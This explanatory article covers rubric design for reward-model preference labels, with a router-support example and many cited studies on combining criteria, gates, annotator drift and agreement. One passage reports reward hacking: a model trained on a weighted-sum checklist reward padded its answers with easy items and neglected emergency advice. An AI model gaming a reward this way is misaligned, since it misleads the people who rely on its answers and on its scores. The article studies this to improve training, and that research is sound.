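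The router company offers "equally good", "both unacceptable" and "can't judge" as separate options. Pairs marked "both unacceptable" show where the assistant needs better answers to choose from. Those marked "can't judge" go to the support engineer who already handles claims that annotators can't verify.

### Turning a scale into yes/no checks

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google study that tested whether many narrow rubric questions work better than a few broad ones. The study covered answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity that drew on personal data, such as readings from wearable devices.

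The team started from a rubric that used Likert scales, where annotators choose one of several points to rate how well a response meets a criterion. It split the criteria into yes/no questions and called the result a Precise Boolean rubric. A broad question about how well an answer uses someone's health data might become several yes/no questions, such as "Does the answer mention their blood sugar?"

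The new list was too long for people to complete, so the team kept only the questions relevant to each query and response, and called the result an Adaptive Precise Boolean rubric. In one version, three medical experts selected the relevant questions by majority vote. In another, Google's Gemini model was used to select them.

Annotators agreed significantly more on the yes/no questions than on the Likert scales. The team measured agreement with the intra-class correlation, which is high when the variation in scores comes mostly from differences between responses rather than between annotators. The shorter list kept this advantage and took annotators about half as long as the scales, so answering several easy questions can evidently be quicker than deciding on one difficult score.

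The study also tested whether the scores reflected quality. For 141 people with conditions such as high cholesterol, a model answered health questions once with all their data and once without the most relevant measurements. An automated judge using the yes/no questions consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without those measurements, while its Likert scores were less consistent and changed less. This is encouraging, but the lower scores were almost guaranteed if many of the yes/no questions were about whether an answer mentioned those measurements.

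The filter is the weakest part of the method. Gemini classified a question's relevance correctly only 77% of the time on average. When it wrongly drops a question, nobody checks for that fault, which is worse than the few seconds lost on an irrelevant question. Metwally and McDuff also acknowledge that the finer distinctions of a Likert scale are sometimes useful. Their annotators judged each response on its own, so the study doesn't show how well yes/no checks would separate two responses that pass nearly all of them.

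### One rubric for everything, or one for each prompt

A company that uses a general rubric writes its criteria and trains annotators only once, and it can compare results across prompts. But those criteria have to be broad enough to fit every prompt, while criteria written for a single prompt can list the facts and steps a good answer needs.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this second approach in *LEGALREWARDBENCH* to build a set of 1,331 response pairs for Chinese legal tasks. Annotators with legal training used a reference answer to write a rubric for each task before anyone judged a pair. A language model then scored the responses against the rubric, except on tasks such as predicting a prison sentence, where a fixed formula did so. The team selected pairs with clearly different scores, had law students check each pair against the rubric, and kept only those where the student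 agreed with the automatic result.

One task asks what a government office should do if a company doesn't pay a fine. The rubric requires three things:

- a written demand stating the amount, the method of payment and the deadline
- an extra charge of 3% a day, up to the amount of the original fine
- an application to a court within three months if the company still hasn't complied or appealed

The rejected response sets out a demand, an extra charge and a court application in three numbered steps, but describes the charge only as "a specified proportion" of the fine. The chosen response is a single block of text that gives the 3% rate and the limit. An annotator asked only whether each answer was clear and complete could easily have chosen the tidier one.

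In a double-blind check of a 5% sample, the students agreed with each other 79% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 96%, for drafting legal documents, but for those tasks the students could also read the model's reasons for its scores. Seeing the same reasons may have led them to the same answer.

Specific criteria take a lot of time to write and check. The students spent 560 hours checking pairs, or about 25 minutes for each pair that the team kept, in addition to the time annotators spent writing rubrics. Models can write rubrics much faster, but not yet as well. When Huang and colleagues had five models write a brief rubric before choosing a response, accuracy changed little for four of them and fell from 80.7% to 71.8% for the fifth. The researchers think the models' criteria were too generic.

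In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models judging pairs of responses were 27 percentage points more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. The benchmark deliberately includes pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, so these surface traits can easily mislead a model that has a poor rubric.

### Before or after seeing the responses

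Zhang and colleagues had annotators write two to ten yes/no checks from the prompt alone. An annotator who has already seen the responses may write criteria that justify a favourite. Prompts often imply requirements they don't state. A walking tour for elderly visitors, for instance, needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students who also co-wrote the study compared responses that included text, images, video and audio. Their guidelines told them to examine both responses before writing down the qualities on which the two differed. For each quality, they marked one response as better or the two as equivalent. Writing the criteria after seeing the responses makes it easier to notice unexpected faults, but also easier to rationalise a choice.

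Even this team found it hard to write usable criteria. It discarded 23% of its samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators disagreed about which response was better. It reports a good Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.701, but as with NVIDIA's cleaned labels, discarding the difficult cases probably raised the figure. First drafts of criteria will probably produce less agreement.

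### What a checklist misses

People who write criteria separately produce different lists. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for business questions. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. When the annotators graded answers with their own rubrics, fewer than half of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. One annotator's list would have left out things that another annotator considered worth checking.

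Merging several lists helps only if the team keeps the unusual items. For RubricBench, two annotators wrote checks separately, and a senior reviewer kept only the checks both annotators agreed on. This removes eccentric criteria, but it can also remove the check for a fault that only one annotator thought of.

A check can also require more than the user asked for. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) includes a task to identify the programming language of a line of code. One automatically generated check for the task is whether the response identifies the "printf" function as characteristic of C. A response that says only "C" answers the user's question but fails the check.

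Even a narrow check can be ambiguous. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two researchers applied a rule that a blind person's guide cane "must have sections that are a white color". The researcher who wrote the rule meant that one white section was enough, but the other looked for at least two.

The more serious problem is a fault that isn't on the list, because annotators can all miss it and still agree perfectly. Suppose a customer mentions that their mother's medical alarm uses the same internet connection. Response B follows the manual and would pass every check the router company has written, but it doesn't warn that the alarm may not work until the connection returns.

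Huang and colleagues had annotators apply the rubric first. If two responses were similar on it and one had a clear problem, such as a serious professional error, annotators could decide on that basis. They could also report criteria they thought were wrong. This brings back some personal judgement, but only for faults the annotator can name.

The router company can combine these approaches with little work because its manual has one page for each fault. It keeps its three general criteria with their described levels, and writes a few yes/no checks for each page of the manual instead of each prompt. For the orange light, the checks cover the cable, the 30-second restart, the call to the provider and any added steps. Annotators answer the checks first, then score the criteria and compare the responses. Finally, they answer an open question, "Does either response contain or leave out anything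 else that could harm this customer or keep them offline?" If they answer yes, they have to quote the words or say what is missing.

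## Combining the criteria into one preference label

The router company's annotators can now score each response on fidelity, actionability and tone, but a reward model is trained on a single label for which response is better. The company therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, and its choice of rule can reverse the label even when everyone agrees on the scores.

Suppose the company stretches its three levels into five-point scales, and an annotator gives these scores:

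| | Fidelity | Actionability | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Response B | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Both lose a point on actionability, A because it never mentions the provider and B because a customer may have to hunt for the WAN port.

### A weighted sum

The most common rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

total = w₁ × fidelity + w₂ × actionability + w₃ × tone

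The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, B wins 4.0 to 3.33. With weights of 0.2 for fidelity, 0.3 for actionability and 0.5 for tone, A wins 3.9 to 3.7. B leads by four points on fidelity and A by two on tone, so A wins whenever tone has more than twice the weight of fidelity.

Few companies would choose such weights on purpose. But annotators who give only an overall verdict weigh the criteria implicitly, and one who responds strongly to warmth may use similar weights.

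More sensible weights still let good scores make up for a disastrous one. With equal weights, a response that scores 1 on fidelity and 5 on the other two criteria averages 3.67. It beats a faithful response that scores 5 on fidelity and 3 and 2 on the others, which averages 3.33. Fidelity needs more than half the total weight to guarantee that a response scoring 5 on it beats one scoring 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes what happened when researchers trained a small Qwen model on a reward of this kind. The model answered medical questions, another model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. The researchers then combined the same criteria in other ways. They tested each version on similar criteria (the rubric score) and on criteria that doctors had written and that played no part in training, such as whether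 an answer states an emergency referral clearly (appropriateness):

| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if the answer meets all of them | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

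A weighted sum can give as much credit to a reminder to drink water as to the right decision about emergency care, and the reminder is much easier to produce. The model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever", and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. The researchers could see the problem before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

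Changing the rule recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but every version in the table still scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. A model did the scoring rather than doctors, and the weighted sum improved answers on writing tasks. The rewards also came directly from a checklist, without preference labels, but a company that computes its labels with a weighted sum would still train its reward model to make the same trade-offs.

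The overall score did about as well as the groups. This somewhat supports letting annotators compare two responses as a whole after they work through the checks, though a person's overall verdict is more prone to the halo effect.

### A gate

A gate is a criterion that a response must pass before its other qualities count:

total = the weighted sum if fidelity is at least 3, and 0 otherwise

Response A scores 1 on fidelity, so it fails regardless of the weights, and B wins. If both responses pass, the one with the higher weighted sum wins. If both fail, the annotator marks the pair "both unacceptable".

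Developers have begun to build gates into training rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using essential and additional criteria. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. They reasoned that without this rule, good marks on the additional criteria could offset a failure on an essential one. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by 1 for each hard constraint that is met and by 0 for each that is violated, so one violation reduces the whole reward to zero. These constraints target tricks for earning undeserved scores.

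Gates discard information because a response that narrowly fails gets the same zero as one that is wrong throughout. Two annotators who differ by a single point at the threshold can also produce opposite labels. In the medical experiment, the researchers also tried a single all-or-nothing test covering every criterion. The model produced a group of answers for each question, and in about two thirds of the groups every answer got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from them.

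A criterion should therefore be a gate only if failing it ruins the response. Fidelity qualifies because an invented step can erase a customer's settings, but tone doesn't because a curt answer can still get the customer back online.

### A strict order of priority

Under a strict order, annotators compare the responses on the most important criterion and look at the next one only if there is a tie. Response B beats Response A if:

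- B has the higher fidelity score, or
- they tie on fidelity and B has the higher actionability score, or
- they tie on both and B has the higher tone score.

This is a lexicographic rule, so called because dictionaries order words the same way. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026), a paper on ranking applicants, contrasts it with a scoring rule, which allows numerical trade-offs. In the router example, B wins on fidelity, so the annotator never considers tone.

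With whole-number scores, sufficiently unequal weights have the same effect as ranking the criteria in strict order. On five-point scales, weights of 25, 5 and 1 reproduce the order exactly, because a one-point lead on fidelity is worth 25 and the largest possible lead on the other two criteria is worth 24. However, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can express a strict order. An ordinary reward model produces one number per response, so it may only approximate the order annotators followed.

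Under a strict order, a trivial difference on the first criterion can decide the label. A response with scores of 5, 1 and 1 beats one with 4, 5 and 5. If fidelity comes first, a perfectly faithful answer that the customer can't use would beat a usable one that lost a point for adding that the router takes a minute to start up. Coarser scales help because they produce more ties, so the later criteria decide more often. If fidelity has only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable, the order works much like a gate.

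Developers can also impose priorities during training. *CONCUR* (2026) lists several methods, including maximising one reward while keeping another within a limit, and maximising rewards in a fixed order. Its own method applies the priority to every pair of responses in a group.

### Separate labels for each criterion

The company could also keep the scores separate and record that B is better on fidelity, A is better on tone, and the two tie on actionability. A single label would lose this detail. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyzes 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose the answer they preferred overall and also scored both answers on safety. On harmlessness, the preferred answer scored lower than the rejected one in 4.0% of comparisons, but it scored no higher in 46.0%. In 19.8%, it scored no higher on any safety criterion. Many of these pairs may have been equally safe, but a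 reward model trained on the preferences alone would still learn little about safety from them.

DeepMind kept two kinds of judgement apart in 2022 when it trained its chatbot Sparrow, as *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes. Annotators chose the responses they preferred. In other conversations, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and recorded whether it had. One reward model learned the preferences, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken each rule. To pick the best of eight candidate answers, DeepMind multiplied the results:

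score = e^p / (e^p + e^m) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the answer's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each q is the probability that the answer follows one of the n rules. The first part is 0.5 for an answer of average appeal and approaches 1 for a very appealing one. The second part is the geometric mean of the q values, so a zero on any rule makes the whole score zero, as a gate would. A low but nonzero q has a much milder effect. With ten rules, an answer that has a 10% chance of following one rule and certainly follows the rest gets 0.79 for the second part. If its first part is 0.9, its score is 0.71, which is higher than the 0.5 of an average answer that breaks no rules.

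For reinforcement learning, DeepMind instead put the preference score and the average rule score on a common scale and added them. Training on preferences alone made people choose Sparrow's answers much more often, but Sparrow also broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, as did training on conversations designed to provoke them. With both changes, Sparrow broke the fewest rules, and people still clearly preferred its answers to the starting model's.

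*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) divided the judgements further. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, unsupported facts and missing information, and the researchers trained a reward model for each type of error. Annotators agreed more about each type than about which answer was better overall, and each task took about six minutes per question. The reward model for missing information identified the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. A reward model trained on overall preferences predicted the preferred answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two models predicted different things, but the low second figure suggests that overall preferences were hard to learn from the roughly 2,800 training examples.

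To train the assistant, Wu and colleagues added the three rewards together with weights, which they could change without collecting new labels. They tried three weights for relevance and left the other two alone:

| Weight on relevance | Passages without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
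| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

These figures come from the reward models, but the researchers saw much the same pattern in most of the 30 examples they read. Answers at the lowest weight were 46% longer than those at the highest and drew more on the source passages. When people compared the standard version (weight 0.3) with a model trained on overall preferences, they preferred the standard version in 30.5% of cases and the other model in 24.5%, and called the rest ties.

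If each criterion has its own label, someone still has to choose the weights for combining them at training time. The company can at least see and correct those weights, but it can't recover the fidelity judgement from a single label that records only that A is better.

### Where personal liking gets back in

Real guidelines mix these rules. According to Search Engine Land, Apple treats harm as a gate, so a harmful response fails however useful it is. When annotators compare two responses, Apple also gives truthfulness and harmlessness strict priority over eloquence and formatting. Annotators rate their satisfaction with each response on four levels, and the software blocks the top level if the response is even slightly harmful, isn't fully truthful, ignores instructions, or is badly written or too long.

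Under these rules, Response A should lose because it adds an invented step to the reference material. But the rules bar a partly truthful response only from the top level. It can still be rated "slightly satisfying", the same as an accurate response with an awkward tone, and annotators then have to remember for themselves that truthfulness comes first. At that point, Apple suggests they ask which response they would rather receive. Search Engine Land adds that an emotionally aware response might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better. This is consistent with putting truthfulness first only if both responses are truthful, and an annotator who overlooks that condition could easily choose Response A.

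A gate also gives great power to whoever decides what it covers, so disputes like the one over Apple's political edits matter more. Apple's list of harms includes violence and fraud, but also anything related to its own brand, people and products.

NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 appear to rank the criteria in a strict order, starting with overall helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues define as a summary of all the other criteria and any quality they miss. Because the first criterion already includes the others, the later criteria can add little to the decision. The strength of the preference also depends on the difference in helpfulness: up to one point means "slightly better", one or two points "better", and two or more "much better".

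The guidelines also have annotators judge errors by their impact, as in the football example. This works only if annotators know what damage an error would cause, and someone who sees only the manual excerpt may think a reset is harmless.

Annotators' taste can affect NVIDIA's labels in several ways besides "slightly better" ratings. When two responses tie on everything else, annotators may follow a subjective preference for simpler or more complex language. Large differences in readability and formatting can make a response "much better". Under the guidelines, length should rarely matter, but when Wang and colleagues searched annotators' written reasons for keywords, 31.2% of the reasons contained words about length or detail, compared with 49.4% for correctness. Some of those words, such as "thorough", may describe substance, so the 31.2% may overstate how often annotators broke the rule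 on length.

Ouyang and colleagues published their instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first but allow an exception. A more helpful response can beat a more truthful or harmless one if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it is much more helpful
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice.

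Response A doesn't qualify for the exception, because it isn't much more helpful than B and is far less truthful. The exception avoids the main weakness of a strict order, which is that a trivial inaccuracy outweighs a large gain in usefulness.

For borderline cases, though, OpenAI told annotators to ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a repeat test with much the same question, and people stuck with a "slightly better" choice only 58.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for "much better". The samples were small, but a tie-break based on liking probably adds a lot of noise. For responses that are similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, OpenAI's instructions have a better tie-break, where annotators ask which one is more likely to harm the end user. If the annotator can't tell, the pair is a tie.

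The training labels had put helpfulness first instead, so OpenAI tested the assistant on priorities it hadn't been trained on. Truthfulness still improved. On tasks that should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues say perhaps its greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when the result could cause harm, which is what one would expect from labels that put helpfulness first.

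### What annotators do when principles conflict

Even a detailed rule leaves some decisions to the annotator. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much room annotators had in two public datasets about safety, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair followed each principle better, if either did. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

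- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of response pairs. When the principles agreed on the better response, annotators should have had nothing to decide, but they chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call this share the annotators' arbitrariness.

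For pairs in conflict, they calculated how often one principle prevailed over another:

supremacy of c over d = conflicts in which the annotator sided with c / all conflicts between c and d

From these shares they estimated a priority weight w for each principle, using the same logistic formula that connects reward scores to choices, so the chance that principle c prevails over principle d is σ(w_c − w_d). In Anthropic's data, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This makes sense for a dataset about avoiding harm. But annotators didn't favor any principle in every conflict, so they weren't treating any as a gate.

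Reward models trained on Anthropic's data roughly reproduced these priorities, ordering 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. The two assistants the researchers trained with those reward models ordered 44% and 71% of the pairs differently from the annotators, slightly more than before the training. So an assistant may not adopt the annotators' priorities even when its reward model roughly reproduces them.

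The arbitrariness figures depend heavily on GPT-4o, whose judgements define the consensus. As expected, when GPT-4o chose between the responses, it went against that consensus less than 1% of the time. Anthropic's annotators also weren't working from the 21 principles, since the company had largely let them use their own ideas of what was harmful. The 28.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels were mistakes, but it does suggest how far labels can stray from a company's principles if annotators never see them.

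Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but probably creates more conflicts, while narrowing the principles reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs undecided. A company can compare its written priorities with its annotators' choices using the supremacy measure, which tracks how often one principle prevails over another when they conflict. If fidelity and tone conflict in 100 pairs and annotators side with tone in 30 of them, the labels don't follow a rule that always puts fidelity first.

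The router company chooses a gate of 3 on fidelity, then weights of 0.5 for fidelity, 0.3 for actionability and 0.2 for tone. The weights therefore only compare responses that would waste at most a few minutes of the customer's time. Annotators record the separate scores and the company calculates the label, so it can change the weights later without paying for new judgements. It also keeps the annotators' own overall comparison. When that differs from the calculated label, a team member reads the pair to see whether a surface trait swayed the annotator or the annotator noticed something that the three criteria miss.

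## Training annotators and revising the rubric

The router company based its rubric on two responses and a list of past failures. Annotators will soon meet cases that the rubric's writers didn't foresee, and the writers may come to disagree with their own wording. The company therefore has to train annotators on a rubric that will change.

### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people use a tool for checking a language model's outputs. Most of them had the model extract names, such as company names, from 100 tweets. They chose criteria and graded the outputs as good or bad. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two people at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After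 seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it", and another wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first.

The participants were setting their own standards, so they were more like people writing a rubric than paid annotators applying one. Paid annotators can also change their minds, but they aren't authorized to change the rules. One participant twice failed an output only to stay consistent with earlier grades. An annotator in that position needs a way to tell the company that a rule seems wrong. Otherwise, the labels will mix the old reading of the rule with the new one.

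Drift isn't always an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how much of it is a reaction to the particular outputs people see. In that study, some themes became less common in people's criteria after they reviewed outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. If most of the router assistant's answers contained a small invention, the rubric's writers might start to treat small inventions as normal. Before relaxing a rule, they can check whether the new version would have passed any of the 50 failed conversations.

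### The pilot and the first rulings

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) describes the usual cycle in annotation projects. Several people label the same documents, measure their agreement and revise the guidelines. Annotators who join later label a small set of documents that already have agreed labels. If they do badly, the team retrains them or, preferably, makes the guidelines clearer.

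Suppose four of the router company's staff, including a support engineer, each label the same 30 pairs. They work alone at first, because a persuasive colleague could talk the others out of a disagreement that annotators will later have. They then discuss each pair they disagree on, quoting the words in the response and the rubric line that led to their score. The person responsible for the product objective decides each case, because a majority vote would only record the group's taste.

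One response gives the manual's steps in a different order, with the restart before the cable check. Two people score it high on fidelity because every step comes from the manual, and two score it in the middle because a customer with a loose cable would waste a few minutes. The level descriptions don't mention order. Another response adds, "Unplugging the router won't erase your settings." This is reassuring, but the manual doesn't mention it, and a customer could lose a lot if it were false. The support engineer confirms that it is true, so the company adds the sentence to the manual and doesn't change the rubric.

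To write a rule about the order of steps, the team can use Kim and colleagues' procedure, which they tested on language models that labelled medical terms. Kim and colleagues group disagreements by type, start with the most common type, and compare those errors with similar cases that the annotator got right. They then write one general rule with its exceptions and check that it doesn't overturn correct labels. The router team's first attempt is "If a response changes the order of the manual's steps, give it no more than a middle score for fidelity." But this would penalise a good response that opens with "You may need to call your provider, but try these two things first." The team therefore limits the rule to the order in which the customer would carry out the steps.

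The team adds both responses to the guidelines as examples. Some evidence suggests that short examples help. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding them to criteria improved agreement between people and a model acting as judge by 2% to 4%. Having a language model expand the criteria reduced agreement by 15% to 20%, probably because the expansion changed their meaning. The team should therefore write its own rulings and keep them short.

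After each revision, the team scores the pilot pairs again to see what effect the change had. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes experts who made only minor edits to their criteria because they couldn't immediately see how a change affected a model judge's scores. The team also needs new pairs to test the revised rubric, since a rule written to settle 30 cases will fit those 30. Kim and colleagues revised their guidelines on 10 documents and measured the result on 100 others.

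Higher agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a revision improved the rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five language models judge responses, then had one of the five rewrite the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most. For news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Discussion may work better for human annotators, because they can ask the people who wrote the rubric what a rule means. The router company should still compare its annotators' new labels with the support engineer's, not only with each other.

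### Gold items and the qualifying test

Gold items are examples with an agreed answer. The pilot provides some, and the router company can make more by adding faults to responses. *RubricCraft* (2026) compares a rubric to a software test, which developers can check by inserting known errors and counting how many the test catches. The company can take Response B and add a reset step, delete the advice to call the provider, or insert a promise. It then knows the right answer for fidelity or actionability without debate.

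The gold items have to vary in style. If the short, plain response always wins, an annotator can pass by choosing the shorter one. Some items should pair an accurate, friendly response with a curt one that contains an error, and some should pair two equally good responses of different lengths.

For NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, annotators took a training course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. The length of such a test matters. Suppose the pass mark is 85%. The table gives the chance that an annotator passes, depending on how often they judge such items correctly:

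| Annotator's true accuracy | 20 items, 17 to pass | 40 items, 34 to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 90% |
| 70% | 11% | 2% |

About one in nine of the weaker annotators passes a 20-item test. Doubling the test to 40 items screens out most of those and also rejects slightly fewer good annotators. A good overall score can still hide a serious weakness, so the company should also require annotators to catch every invented step that could do damage.

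Annotators who pass may drift later. To detect this, the company can hide gold items among their ordinary work and occasionally show them a pair they have already judged. It should check the results for each criterion separately, because an annotator may stay accurate on fidelity while becoming more generous about tone. It also has to replace the gold items regularly, since people remember them, and update the gold answers whenever a ruling changes, so that annotators who follow the new rule aren't marked wrong.

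### An unclear rubric or a careless annotator

The pattern of disagreement usually suggests the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators split on the same few responses, and both sides can quote the rubric | The rubric is unclear | Make a ruling and add an example |
| One annotator gets many items wrong, including easy ones, and judges the same pair differently on different days | The annotator is careless or rushed | Check the workload, then retrain or remove them |
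| One annotator makes the same kind of mistake every time | The annotator has misunderstood a rule | Explain the rule, and reword it if others make the mistake |
| Nearly everyone gives the same "wrong" answer to a gold item | The gold answer or the rubric is wrong | Review both before blaming anyone |
| Annotators disagree about something they can't look up | They lack the material they need | Supply it |

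The last pattern occurred in *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Annotators compared messages written by AI assistants and marked whether each one leaked private information or left out something relevant. Kappa was 0.56 for leaks but only 0.12 for omissions. Part of the difference is statistical. Annotators marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses, so they would agree about 72% of the time by chance, and they actually agreed 75.8% of the time. Another problem was that they saw only the two messages, without the emails and records that the assistants had drawn on. They judged omissions largely by what the other message contained, and a fact missing from both would have been very hard to notice. Router annotators without the manual would have the same difficulty.

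Disagreement with colleagues is weak evidence of carelessness. Hosking and colleagues' annotators missed most of the factual errors in confident responses, and in a group like that, a careful annotator would often be in the minority. If four of five annotators miss the problem with Response A's reset step, a company that removes people for disagreeing will remove the one who caught it by reading the manual. Gold items protect careful annotators because the company compares each person's answers with the right answers instead of with other annotators' answers. Asking annotators to quote the words behind their scores also protects them.

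### HelpSteer2's agreement at three stages

After the improvements that raised agreement on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA filtered the labels once more. Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa at all three stages:

| Quality | Initial labels | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
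| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The improvements included rulings on edge cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns in the conversation and how to score helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But the team made other changes in the same period. Its vendor, Scale AI, had people review each annotation at least twice, and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered "untrusted". When the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more scored the response, and the team kept the three scores that agreed most.

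In the final step, the team dropped pairs on which the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, the vendor and the team discarded about half of all annotations.

These figures don't show how much the clearer guidelines contributed. The last column shows what filtering can do alone, since that step involved no new rulings. Kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness, which the team was filtering on, and for correctness, which closely follows helpfulness, but by only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Part of the earlier increase probably also came from choosing the three closest scores, which raises kappa by discarding disagreement. The cleaned data trained strong reward models, but that doesn't show how much each change contributed either.

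To measure how much of a gain in agreement comes from the rubric itself, a team can randomly split similar annotators into two groups, give one the old guidelines and the other the new ones, and compare agreement within each group on the same pairs before removing any data. Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment did roughly this and showed that guidelines alone can have a large effect on agreement. HelpSteer2 doesn't establish that its guidelines had such an effect.

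### Labels made under an older version

If the company changes a rule and trains on labels from both before and after the change, the reward model learns a blend of the two rules. Relabelling all the old examples is expensive and usually unnecessary.

The company can limit relabeling by recording the rubric's version with every label. If it changes only the weights, it can recalculate the labels from the scores for each criterion. If it changes one criterion, annotators need to rescore only that criterion, and only for the responses the change affects.

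Suppose the company has 5,000 labeled pairs when it makes the rule about the order of steps. It finds 600 pairs in which at least one response changes the order, and has annotators judge 100 of them again under the new rule. They also rejudge 100 of the other 4,400, because people change some of their answers even when the rules stay the same. If 30 labels change in the first sample and 8 in the second, the rule probably accounts for most of the changes in the first. The company then relabels the remaining 500 affected pairs and keeps the other labels. If about 8 labels change in each sample, the rule made little difference, and the company can keep all the old labels.

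If the team can't identify which pairs a rubric change affects, it should relabel a random sample of the whole dataset. It can drop labels that it can't redo, but it should first check whether they come mostly from one kind of question, since dropping them would then leave the reward model with little training on that kind.

### Help with checking

Unlike NVIDIA, the company Skywork AI let its annotators use AI tools, under strict rules, and tested whether they helped. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. The researchers used each set to improve the same reward model, which began with an average score of 71.0 on a group of benchmarks:

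| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Model-written notes as well, with the qualities to look for and a guideline for that prompt | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Before the annotators started, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may therefore be noise, and the benefit of the notes is uncertain. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much less likely to be noise, but some of it may come from the protocol's detailed rules for each type of task rather than from the tools. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and had a language model run code, but they couldn't leave the decision to a model.

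Liu and colleagues also measured how often several labelling methods agreed with labels that people had already made using these tools. People without AI tools agreed with those labels 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Language models alone agreed 75% and 63% of the time, and models guided by people's labels agreed 87% and 77% of the time. Retrieving similar human-labelled pairs as examples for these models raised agreement to 93% and 84%. The comparison is unfair to people without tools, because annotators with tools made the reference labels.

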